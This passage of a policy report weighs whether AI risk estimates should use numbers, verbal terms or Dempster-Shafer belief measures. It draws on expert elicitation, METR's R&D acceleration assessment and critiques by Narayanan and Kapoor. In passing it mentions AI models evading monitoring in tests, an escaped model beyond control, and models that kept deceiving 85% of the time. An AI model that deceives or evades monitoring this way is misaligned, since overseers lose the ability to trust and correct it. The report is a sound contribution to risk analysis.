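The experts expected losses from ransomware to rise as AI models solved harder tasks. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of groups, than about the chances of success, and they disagreed about quantities most for the hardest tasks. In the resulting distribution, the average loss was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results. A few simulated runs with very large losses can raise the average this much, and so can a few pessimistic experts. If eight experts expected $20 million and the ninth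 expected $1 billion, the average would be about $129 million, even though none of them expected that amount.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some seem to have judged their own uncertainty much better than others. One expert's estimate was a third of the figure for a world without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked. These checks don't measure accuracy, since all nine experts could agree and still be wrong.

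Only the ransomware model used a panel of human experts. For the other eight, the team prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the simulated specialists' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage were all 70% too low, the final figure would be too low by a factor of 37. The human experts predicted much larger increases in total risk than the simulated ones did, in some comparisons more than ten times larger.

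By the models' estimates, the best AI of October 2025 already increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. But Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published them so that experts could find where they disagree, and the experiment did reveal such disagreements. A regulator who saw the two ransomware estimates would know to ask about the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and would not need to ask about the chances of success.

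Murray and colleagues give two reasons their method could understate the risk. It captures experts' uncertainty about average values, so it can miss rare, enormous losses. It also treats the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, although easier attacks should attract more people. For example, if it is equally likely that there are 10 attackers with a 1% success rate or 50 with a 5% rate, and each tries once, the expected number of successes is 1.3. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives only 0.9.

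A bigger limitation for this report's question is that the experts had historical data on ransomware, so they were adjusting known attack rates and ransom sizes. Murray and colleagues also want to apply the method to biological weapons and loss of control over AI, but they acknowledge that loss of control has no comparable baseline. For that risk, the experts would have to estimate the starting figure as well as the adjustment.

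### Wide bands instead of exact probabilities

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask for less precision. In probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear and aerospace engineers analyze risks with fault trees and event trees, which they can often fill in from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that an AI model doesn't divide into such parts, and that it might fail in ways nobody had put in the diagram. They compare the task to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

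Their assessors consider how a model's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use could each lead to harm. They then place each harm in a likelihood band and a severity band, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. The bands are wide, for example a factor of ten. To choose a likelihood band, Murray and colleagues explain, an assessor can multiply the chance that a capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that harm follows. With 50%, 10% and 1%, the result is 1 in 2,000. If the last figure should have been 1.5%, the result is about 1 in 1,300, which is in the same band, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

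SaferAI's method examines a few representative scenarios in depth, while this one covers many more in less detail. Murray and colleagues think the number of scenarios could become overwhelming. The greater breadth suits a regulator who worries about what a developer has left out. Wide bands are also a more honest way to report judgements that experts can't make to within a factor of two. These bands are less helpful when a legal limit falls inside one. For example, a developer whose estimate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 hasn't shown that it meets a limit of 1 in 20,000.

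### Where a risk threshold would enter

Murray and colleagues cite a limit of this kind from aviation. Under US rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. They would like regulators or developers to set risk thresholds for AI too. The regulator would divide the total allowed risk among representative scenarios and judge the developer's safeguards against each share, much as in the scheme Stelling and colleagues favour.

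Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose a more moderate use of numbers in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). One of their examples of a risk threshold is a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They consider such thresholds more principled than the capability thresholds in developers' current if-then rules, but think risk estimates are not yet reliable enough to decide individual cases. So they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

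Suppose a company will accept at most $100 million a year in extra ransomware damage, and its experts expect a model to cause more than that once it can solve the third of five hacking tasks. The company makes the third task its capability threshold and tests whether each new model can solve it, which has a clear answer. But the choice of the third task over the second or fourth still depends on subjective probabilities, and outsiders can check that choice only if the company publishes how it was made.

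Koessler and colleagues think that regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds, and that the thresholds could play a more direct part in decisions if risk estimates improve. This seems the most defensible version of the case for numbers at present. It also fits the warning from SaferAI's researchers, who want people to debate their figures before anyone acts on them.

### How readers interpret "unlikely"

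The objection that numbers are unreliable can also be made against words, which people may interpret very differently. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates, gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 Kent's office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by its Soviet-aligned neighbours was a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what that meant, Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, having taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

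These people had debated the text together and still didn't know they disagreed. Kent proposed a fixed scale on which "probably not" meant about 30%, give or take 10 points, but many analysts resisted it.

In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "unlikely" means a probability below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10% and "very likely" above 90%. In an experiment published in 2009, Budescu, Broomell and Por had 223 people read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and state the probability they thought the panel intended. The readers' answers were too close to 50%, even when they had the official definitions to hand. Answers were more accurate when the numerical range appeared next to the word in the sentence.

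In a larger study published in 2014, Budescu and colleagues repeated the comparison with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages and found the same pattern. Readers took the words to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended, and adding the numbers brought their answers closer to the definitions. So a developer would have to print the range every time it used the word in a safety case, because attaching a glossary wouldn't solve the problem.

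The climate panel's scale is also too coarse at low probabilities for AI safety cases. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%, so it applies to both a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe and a 1 in a million chance. An AI regulator could define more terms for smaller probabilities, but readers would need the numbers to tell the terms apart.

Verbal expressions of probability would lose information even if everyone understood them perfectly. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues measured this loss in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a world politics forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They rounded the forecasters' exact percentages to the categories that common expressions stand for, including the terms recommended to US intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently made the forecasts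 less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters.

Replacing a numerical probability with a verbal term can make a forecast less accurate. On the US intelligence scale, "very unlikely" covers 5% to 20%, with a midpoint of 12.5%. Suppose a forecaster gives a 6% probability to events that happen 6% of the time. One standard penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's average penalty is 0.0564. Rounding 6% to 12.5% raises it by about 7%, to 0.0606. This comparison favors verbal terms because it assumes that every reader knows the midpoint.

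### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains an example from AI, though it concerns the speed of research rather than the probability of a catastrophe. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read put the central estimate just below 2 and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

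The public sentence was equally consistent with 1.97 and 1.2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, and a reader trying to judge whether they had would want to know which figure it was. The sentence contains a number, so it would have satisfied a rule that only required numbers. The rule would have to require a central estimate and a range.

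According to Brinsa, most of METR's team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficult the test tasks are gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Because METR gave all these figures, a critic can see that the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow.

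People who repeat an estimate often drop its range. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year before. Publishing a number also doesn't make the evidence for it public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders know what METR believes and how strongly, but they have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A regulator that requires numbers would also need the right to see the evidence, in private if necessary.

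### Questions that resolve within months

The main objection to this case is that the forecasting evidence comes from the wrong kind of question. Questions in the tournament that Friedman and colleagues studied typically closed within months, when the answers became known. Nobody may ever find out whether a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe was the right figure. Friedman and colleagues found that their result didn't depend on short horizons, but even their longest horizons were short compared with the wait for a rare disaster.

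The tournament can't show how much precision is worth at very low probabilities either. If the true chance of an event is 1 in 20,000 and a forecaster says 1 in 1,000, the squared penalty rises by less than one millionth on average. Yet a regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would reject the model at 1 in 1,000 and approve it at 1 in 20,000. The tournament is good evidence that experts should write "6%" instead of "very unlikely", but it gives no reason to think that they can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 20,000.

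The evidence about how people read probability words doesn't depend on whether the predicted events happen. Kent's colleagues disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant when they approved the phrase, regardless of whether anyone later invaded Yugoslavia. If a developer writes "very low" to mean 1 in 100,000 and an official reads it as 1 in 100, the official has been misinformed whether or not a catastrophe happens.

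Supporters of numbers also point out that parts of an estimate can be checked long before the whole. Murray and colleagues note that if a model of cyber risk predicts ten times the usual damage and yearly losses don't change, the analysts know they should recheck their assumptions. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Estimates of AI's effect on research have already been tested in this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate was about 2 times. Because Greenblatt had given a range, anyone could see that it was probably too low, and by roughly how much.

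This reply works best for risks like ransomware, where attacks happen every year and most links in the chain leave records. It is weaker for a catastrophe caused by an AI model that escapes its developer's control. Analysts could check some early links, such as how often models evade monitoring in tests, but later ones, such as whether anyone could stop an escaped model, may have no record at all. When the probabilities are multiplied together, an unchecked guess of 1 in 1,000 for one of those later links affects the result as much as all the measurements before it.

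## The case for refusing numbers without base rates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't act on forecasts of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They think forecasters have nothing solid on which to base these numbers, so a government can't use them to justify its decisions. They don't mind such forecasts as academic work or for companies' private use. They also largely agree with Scott Alexander, who argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that one-off events, such as people landing on Mars by 2050, can have probabilities.

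### Past cases, models and judgement

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by citing past cases, deducing the probability from a trusted model, or asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents, and they can tolerate an estimate that might change by 20% depending on which data they use. Political events are harder because it is less clear which past cases are comparable. A Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think the problem is much worse for extinction from AI, because no past event resembles it closely enough to support a probability estimate.

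A good model can make up for a missing base rate, even when the probability is tiny. Nobody has seen an asteroid impact destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. In 2022 Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the Moon to put the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. But asteroids obey well-understood physics, while the risk from AI depends on future technology and on how governments respond to it, and nobody has a trusted model of either.

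Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the remaining option, judgement, also has to draw on past cases or some model, even if the forecaster can't explain how. Without either, they argue, the forecaster is guessing. They note that such guesses about AI differ by orders of magnitude, and they calculate that no one could ever tell from an ordinary track record that a forecaster exaggerates rare risks.

Risk analysts may struggle to find suitable experts to question. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* worried that few people understand both AI development and the fields where AI could do harm. Some suggested skilled forecasters as a partial substitute, but others doubted that forecasting skill would carry over to such technical questions.

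The argument is strongest against numbers with no evidence behind them. Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of a reference class a matter of degree, and most safety cases fall between car insurance, which has many past cases to draw on, and extinction, which has none. Their argument may not apply to the measured parts of a developer's estimate, such as how often a safeguard fails, even if it applies to the rest.

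### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state can't legitimately restrict anyone on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". People can't opt out of a law the way a gambler can ignore a tipster's odds on a horse race. An official who bans the free release of a model because of a forecast has to explain the forecast to those who lose by the ban, and that explanation has to come from the forecaster.

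They later applied this principle to licences for AI models in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay also calls the risk of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals "speculative", meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They would prefer governments to fund research that could settle the question about AI rather than act on a probability that mostly reflects ignorance.

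In 2024 they wrote about high forecasts that people used to argue for restrictions, whereas a developer that submits a figure of 1 in 20,000 is using a low forecast to win permission. Without relevant past cases or a trusted model, the developer can't defend that figure any better than an activist can defend 10%.

Risk estimates in safety cases probably err in a different direction from the extinction forecasts that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss. They list reasons why those forecasts might be too high, for example that AI research attracts people who already believe the technology will change the world. They set aside reasons why the forecasts might be too low, because the people who wanted restrictions at the time were citing high ones. Developers have strong reasons to err on the low side, because they are under pressure to outpace competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of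 the harm they cause (Kolt, 2024).

The legitimacy premise doesn't transfer as neatly. A regulator that refuses permission owes the developer an explanation for restricting it, but granting permission exposes everyone else to some risk, and they could fairly ask for an explanation too. It would be a poor explanation to say that the company thought harm was unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss what a state owes the people whose freedom it limits, but say much less about what it owes people who bear a risk it allowed.

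### An attempt to find reference classes

Zach Freitas-Groff tried in 2023 to find past cases that could at least provide a starting point. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, considers AI that is more capable than people across the board, and looks for earlier events that its arrival might resemble. These are the resulting estimates of the chance of human extinction over 50 years:

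| Past cases | Range | Weighted average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids and engineered diseases | 0 to 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Harm from AI systems so far, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and medicines | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% |
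| Extinctions of other species after a newly capable species appears | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. The figures also vary greatly within a single row, where the same evidence gives different averages depending on the definition of a "newly capable species". Half of all large animal species died out shortly after humans arrived, which suggests 50%. But humans are one of eight great ape species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so the average for a great ape is about 6%. Among the 450 or so primate species, it is 0.1%.

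Another problem with the row for inventions is that no invention has ever caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff therefore uses a standard formula for small samples, which in effect adds half an imaginary extinction and half a harmless invention to the record. Without the added half-extinction, the estimated risk would be zero. If 7 past inventions count as threatening, the estimated risk from the next one is 0.5 ÷ 8, or about 6%. If 80 count, it is 0.5 ÷ 81, or about 0.6%.

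The result also depends on the averaging method. An ordinary weighted average of the rows gives about 4%, while a geometric mean, which multiplies the figures and takes a root, gives 0.03%. They differ because the two methods treat extreme values differently. For example, the ordinary average of 1 in 10 and 1 in 100,000 is about 1 in 20, while the geometric mean is 1 in 1,000. Freitas-Groff thinks reasonable choices lead to anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 by 2070, and describes the work as rough and dependent on subjective judgement.

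Reference classes do exist, but the choice among them largely determines the answer, which was Narayanan and Kapoor's practical point. In their essay, a year after Freitas-Groff's attempt, they dismissed several such comparisons, including animal extinctions, because none shows whether people could lose control of a highly capable AI. The estimates also concern decades of superhuman AI, so a regulator couldn't apply them to a single model released this year.

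The exercise is still useful. Freitas-Groff considers the complaint that it leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps offering whichever comparison suits it. The reply is that everyone can at least see which comparison a high or low number depends on. Someone very worried about AI, for example, is probably relying on what humans did to other animals. A regulator could ask a developer which past cases its figure of 1 in 20,000 is based on, and what the figure would have been with two or three others.

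### How a weak number can mislead

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that people can give a weak number little weight, though a regulator might reply that it can. Most probabilities that people come across have a proper method behind them, so people tend to trust a risk estimate more when it contains a number, even a made-up one.

In 2016, *The Atlantic* reported an economic model's assumption about the yearly chance of human extinction as if it were a vetted scholarly estimate. The magazine added a correction, which misstated the number by a factor of ten.

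Experiments only partly support this worry. In a 2017 study, Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security professionals estimates in words or in numbers. Those who read numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information, the opposite of what one would expect if numbers created false confidence. But when participants made their own estimates, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were bad at the task. This suggests that a number in a safety case may mislead its author more than its reader.

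Readers can also understand a number and still disagree about what it means for policy. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 15% and called this techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a number about a thousand times smaller.

The evidence is better for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards whatever number a person has just seen. In a 2006 study by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, German lawyers rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence for a shoplifter. The average sentence was about eight months among those who rolled a 9 and about five among those who rolled a 3. The lawyers knew that the number came from dice, so an official may likewise be swayed by a developer's number even when they know it is a guess.

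The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates of a very small probability. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same group some examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the blank in "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. The examples and the format changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Experts who have thought about the question for years might also give more consistent answers. But a developer that questions its own experts chooses both the format and the examples, and this result suggests that it should have to disclose them.

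A developer could also adjust its estimate until it met a limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in 20,000 and the developer's estimate, the product of four factors, is 1 in 10,000. Lowering each factor by 16% would bring the estimate below the limit. If nobody has measured the factors, a critic would struggle to show that any of the new values was wrong.

Experts' estimates can shift toward their employer's interest without any dishonesty. In an experiment published in 2013, Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders for risk, telling some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, even with standard scoring systems. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on people who write AI safety cases, but their employers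 have at least as strong an interest in the result.

The structure of an argument can change the number as well. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) multiplied the probabilities of several premises and got about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070, which he raised to above 10% a year later. He prefers such numbers to phrases like "significant risk", but warns that adding premises tends to push the answer down, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, while ten give 11%. Using very few premises has the opposite fault, since it can hide how many things have to go wrong. A developer that wants a low number therefore has a reason to divide its argument into many steps.

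### Critics who expect a catastrophe

Some of the people most worried about AI also dislike single-number estimates of its risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI for more than two decades, objects to asking people for their "p(doom)", their overall probability that AI will destroy humanity. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his objections. The probability depends on how people respond to the risk, so it makes little sense without a stated course of action. People can give the same number for very different reasons, and most have no training in calibration. Yudkowsky also thinks that forcing an intuition into a number may distort it, and that people use the number like an astrological sign, to show what kind of person they are.

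Yudkowsky would rather ask which minimum policy would prevent extinction than estimate its probability. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, refuses to give a number because asking for one off the cuff suggests it matters more than it does. *Stop talking about p(doom)* adds that listeners may not know what "doom" covers, or whether a speaker has adjusted the number for other people's views.

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's objections, several people defended narrower probabilities, such as the chance of an AI takeover given certain facts about a model and certain precautions. A well-written safety case gives a probability of this kind, for one model, a stated set of safeguards and a defined harm, so the complaints about undefined doom and unstated actions mostly don't apply.

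Equal risk estimates can hide different reasons. Suppose two developers each report a risk of 1 in 20,000. One has a weak model that would struggle to do serious harm even without safeguards, and the other has a dangerous model behind strong safeguards. If thieves stole both models and removed the safeguards, only the second would become a serious threat. A regulator who compared only the reported risks would miss this difference.

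### Licence or notice

The best reply to this is that a regulator who refuses a number still has to decide what to do about the model. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, points out that they make predictions too. It argues that their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction "invites the question, 'by how much?'" A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident in that claim if nobody can estimate the risk.

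Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of probabilities, such as protecting whistleblowers, which does little harm if AI is harmless and helps if it isn't. But they ask that policies be helpful "even if the risk is negligible", and the same reader suggested that policies should also help if the risk is high. Both conditions are hard to meet when deciding whether to release a particular model, because blocking a harmless model wastes its benefits and allowing a dangerous one could be disastrous. Waiting for better evidence doesn't avoid the choice, because, as *Radical Optionality* notes, delay has its own risks.

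The effect of striking out a number depends on what the law allows when the regulator does nothing. Suppose the regulator strikes out a developer's estimate of 1 in 20,000 and an outside critic's estimate of 1 in 200 because neither has a base rate. Under a licensing system, the developer still can't release the model until the regulator approves it, whereas under a notice system the developer can release it after informing the regulator, unless the regulator intervenes.

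| | Regulator strikes out the developer's 1 in 20,000 | Regulator strikes out the critic's 1 in 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | The developer loses support for its application | The regulator loses a reason to refuse |
| Notice | The release can still go ahead | The regulator loses a reason to intervene |

A consistent regulator would reject both estimates. If a licence required a probability below 1 in 20,000, no developer could qualify, however harmless its model. That would ban new models, the sort of restriction Narayanan and Kapoor oppose. Under a notice system, rejecting such estimates would favour release, because the regulator would need another reason to intervene.

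Blocking a release isn't always the cautious option. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Politico that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use models internally. Extra barriers to release wouldn't change that use, and they would delay outside experts from examining the models. Politico adds that mandatory approval could violate the US Constitution's limits on censorship before publication if models count partly as speech.

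### Who has to prove what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that this burden is heavier when the restriction anticipates harm that no one has yet demonstrated, falls on companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal process of government.

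This fits a notice system fairly well. The regulator should have to justify stopping a release, and it could do so with test results that show a dangerous ability or a broken safeguard, without stating an overall probability. Demanding the developer's evidence should require much less justification, since it restricts the developer far less. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support transparency requirements.

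In a licensing system, the developer should bear the burden of proof. It knows the model best, it expects to profit, and other people would suffer most of the harm. The legislature would already have had to justify the restriction when it decided to require licences. But the developer needs a realistic way to meet that burden. If the law requires a probability and the regulator rejects every probability without a base rate, the legislature has in effect banned the models without having to defend a ban.

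A rule against numbers would also have to cover verbal ratings. A developer with no past cases or trusted model to support "1 in 20,000" has no better support for "very low". If the regulator rejected only the number, the developer could make the same claim in words, which are harder to dispute. Words probably suggest less precision, but they are even easier to fit under a limit, because a developer can call 1 in 1,000 "very low" without changing its assumptions.

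Narayanan and Kapoor want a less strict rule, under which forecasters explain their method and evidence so that policymakers can decide whether the justification is good enough. A regulator that went further and struck out both numbers and ratings would still have to decide whether the test results, the failure rates of safeguards and the arguments about what the model can't do made the risk acceptable. That decision would be as subjective as the developer's estimate. The regulator doesn't profit from the release, which is a good reason to prefer its judgement. But if it never says how likely it thought a catastrophe was, the people affected by its decision don't get the explanation that Narayanan and Kapoor think a government owes them.

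## The case for measures of uncertainty other than probability

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to see the evidence behind a forecast, but a single probability doesn't show how much evidence there is. One developer might arrive at 1 in 20,000 after years of testing and another after an afternoon's discussion. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues that regulators should respond by asking for more numbers. Lohn starts from forecasts of existential catastrophe in which a worried group gave a probability 250 times higher than a sceptical group did, and suspects that they differed partly because people were answering different questions.

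### A die with three unseen faces

Lohn imagines a six-sided die of which a player has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The player doesn't know which face will come up, because of randomness, or what is on the other three faces, because of ignorance. Looking at those three faces would remove the ignorance but not the randomness.

A player has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Lohn uses "Belief" as a technical term for how strongly the evidence supports an outcome. The Belief in a star on the next roll is 1/6, because only one face definitely has a star. Its Plausibility, which measures how far the evidence leaves a star possible, is 4/6, because the three unseen faces might also have stars. A player who is asked for the probability might assume that the unseen faces resemble the seen ones and say 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility,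 3/6, measures the player's ignorance. Once the player has seen every face, the Belief, Plausibility and probability are the same.

The mathematics comes from Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, who developed it in the 1960s and 1970s. As Sentz and Ferson (2002) explain in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, an analyst divides a total "mass" of 1 among sets of possibilities. For the die, 1/6 goes to "star", 2/6 to "blank" and 3/6 to "star or blank". The Belief in a claim is the total mass on sets that guarantee it, and its Plausibility is the total mass on sets that are compatible with it. It follows that

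Plausibility of a claim = 1 − Belief in its opposite

With ordinary probability, the player has to split the remaining 3/6 between "star" and "blank". Sentz and Ferson give the example of a machine that failed because of one of its three components. An expert assigns a probability of 0.3 to the component they know about, but knows nothing about the other two. A common convention would assign 0.35 to each of those, which is far more precise than the expert's knowledge justifies.

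Lohn thinks that probability works well for ordinary cyberattacks, which are common enough to produce statistics, but that uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes mostly from ignorance. In one experiment, for example, AI models that had begun to deceive kept deceiving 85% of the time. This result is little help in predicting when a model outside the experiment would start to deceive anyone, or how people would respond.

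### Two meanings of 0.25

Lohn proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. For a star on the die, this triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability by leaving out the ignorance:

probability = certainty that it will happen ÷ (certainty that it will + certainty that it won't)

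The worried group's probability of 0.25 could therefore stand for very different states of knowledge:

| Triplet | Probability | Belief in catastrophe | Plausibility of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

An expert with the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0] is like an engineer who knows that a type of rocket fails on one launch in four. Further study wouldn't change the estimate, so the regulator should require stronger safeguards or refuse permission. An expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way. A few months of testing could change that expert's estimate a lot, so the regulator has a much better reason to delay the decision and pay for the tests.

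The developer's 1 in 20,000 is ambiguous in the same way. It could come from [0.00005, 0.99995, 0], or from [0.000005, 0.099995, 0.9], where the developer is ignorant of 90% of what matters. A safety case is supposed to supply the middle number, which represents the evidence that a catastrophe won't happen. If a developer has only found no evidence of danger, its Belief in catastrophe is low, but the Plausibility of catastrophe may still be high.

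Lohn's formula would give a catastrophe a probability of 1 if an expert had a tiny amount of evidence for it, none against it and 0.999 ignorance. A formula that split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would turn [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] into a probability of 0.499, whereas Lohn's gives 0.25. Regulators would therefore do better to ask for the triplet directly than to work backwards from a probability. Similarly, Lohn's main recommendation is that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong it is that it won't.

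Lohn acknowledges that the answers would still be attempts "to quantify the unknowable". They might be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had less practice with them. Their purpose is to show where experts disagree. The sceptical and worried groups could in principle have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differed only in how much evidence they saw against it. Lohn doubts they did, because the worried group was swayed by past cases in which more intelligent species wiped out less intelligent ones, whereas the sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly. But nobody asked either group the extra questions.

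### Dempster's rule and two witnesses

A regulator who collects several experts' answers has to combine them. Dempster's rule does this by multiplying masses and discarding contradictions. Lohn illustrates the problem with two witnesses to a murder. Mrs Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, and Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. Suppose there was only one killer and the witnesses' reliability is independent. An unreliable witness might still be right by luck, so their testimony is not evidence of anyone's guilt or innocence.

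| | Scarlett reliable (0.75) | Scarlett unreliable (0.25) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peacock reliable (0.80) | Contradiction: 0.60 | Mustard: 0.20 |
| Peacock unreliable (0.20) | Plum: 0.15 | No information: 0.05 |

The witnesses can't both be reliable, so the rule removes the 0.60 and divides the remaining masses by 0.40 so that they add up to 1. This gives 0.50 for Mustard, 0.375 for Plum and 0.125 for no information. The Belief in Mustard's guilt is 0.50 and its Plausibility is 0.625. If the witnesses were a developer's tester who found a model harmless and an outside tester who found it dangerous, the same calculation would give a Belief of 0.50 in "harmless" and 0.375 in "dangerous". These results would not show the regulator that 60% of the original mass was contradictory.

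### Zadeh's two doctors

Dempster's rule can go badly wrong when sources conflict, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed. In the version of his example that Sentz and Ferson recount, one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour. Another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they both allow, and its combined mass is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The rule discards the contradictory combinations and rescales what is left, dividing 0.0001 by 0.0001. This makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

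One reply is that the doctors' judgements are at fault. Each made the extreme claim that the other's diagnosis had a probability of exactly zero, and if they really are certain about what they rule out, only a tumour remains. Bayes' rule gives the same answer as Dempster's rule when the experts express no ignorance and all the diagnoses start out equally likely, so ordinary probability has the same problem. If each doctor had allowed a 1% chance of the other's diagnosis and lowered their own to 98%, the combined probability of a tumour would have been about 0.5%. Critics say that this changes the example instead of solving it. *DSmT*, a paper that advocates a rival theory, makes the same objection to a reply that allows the patient to have more than one of the illnesses.

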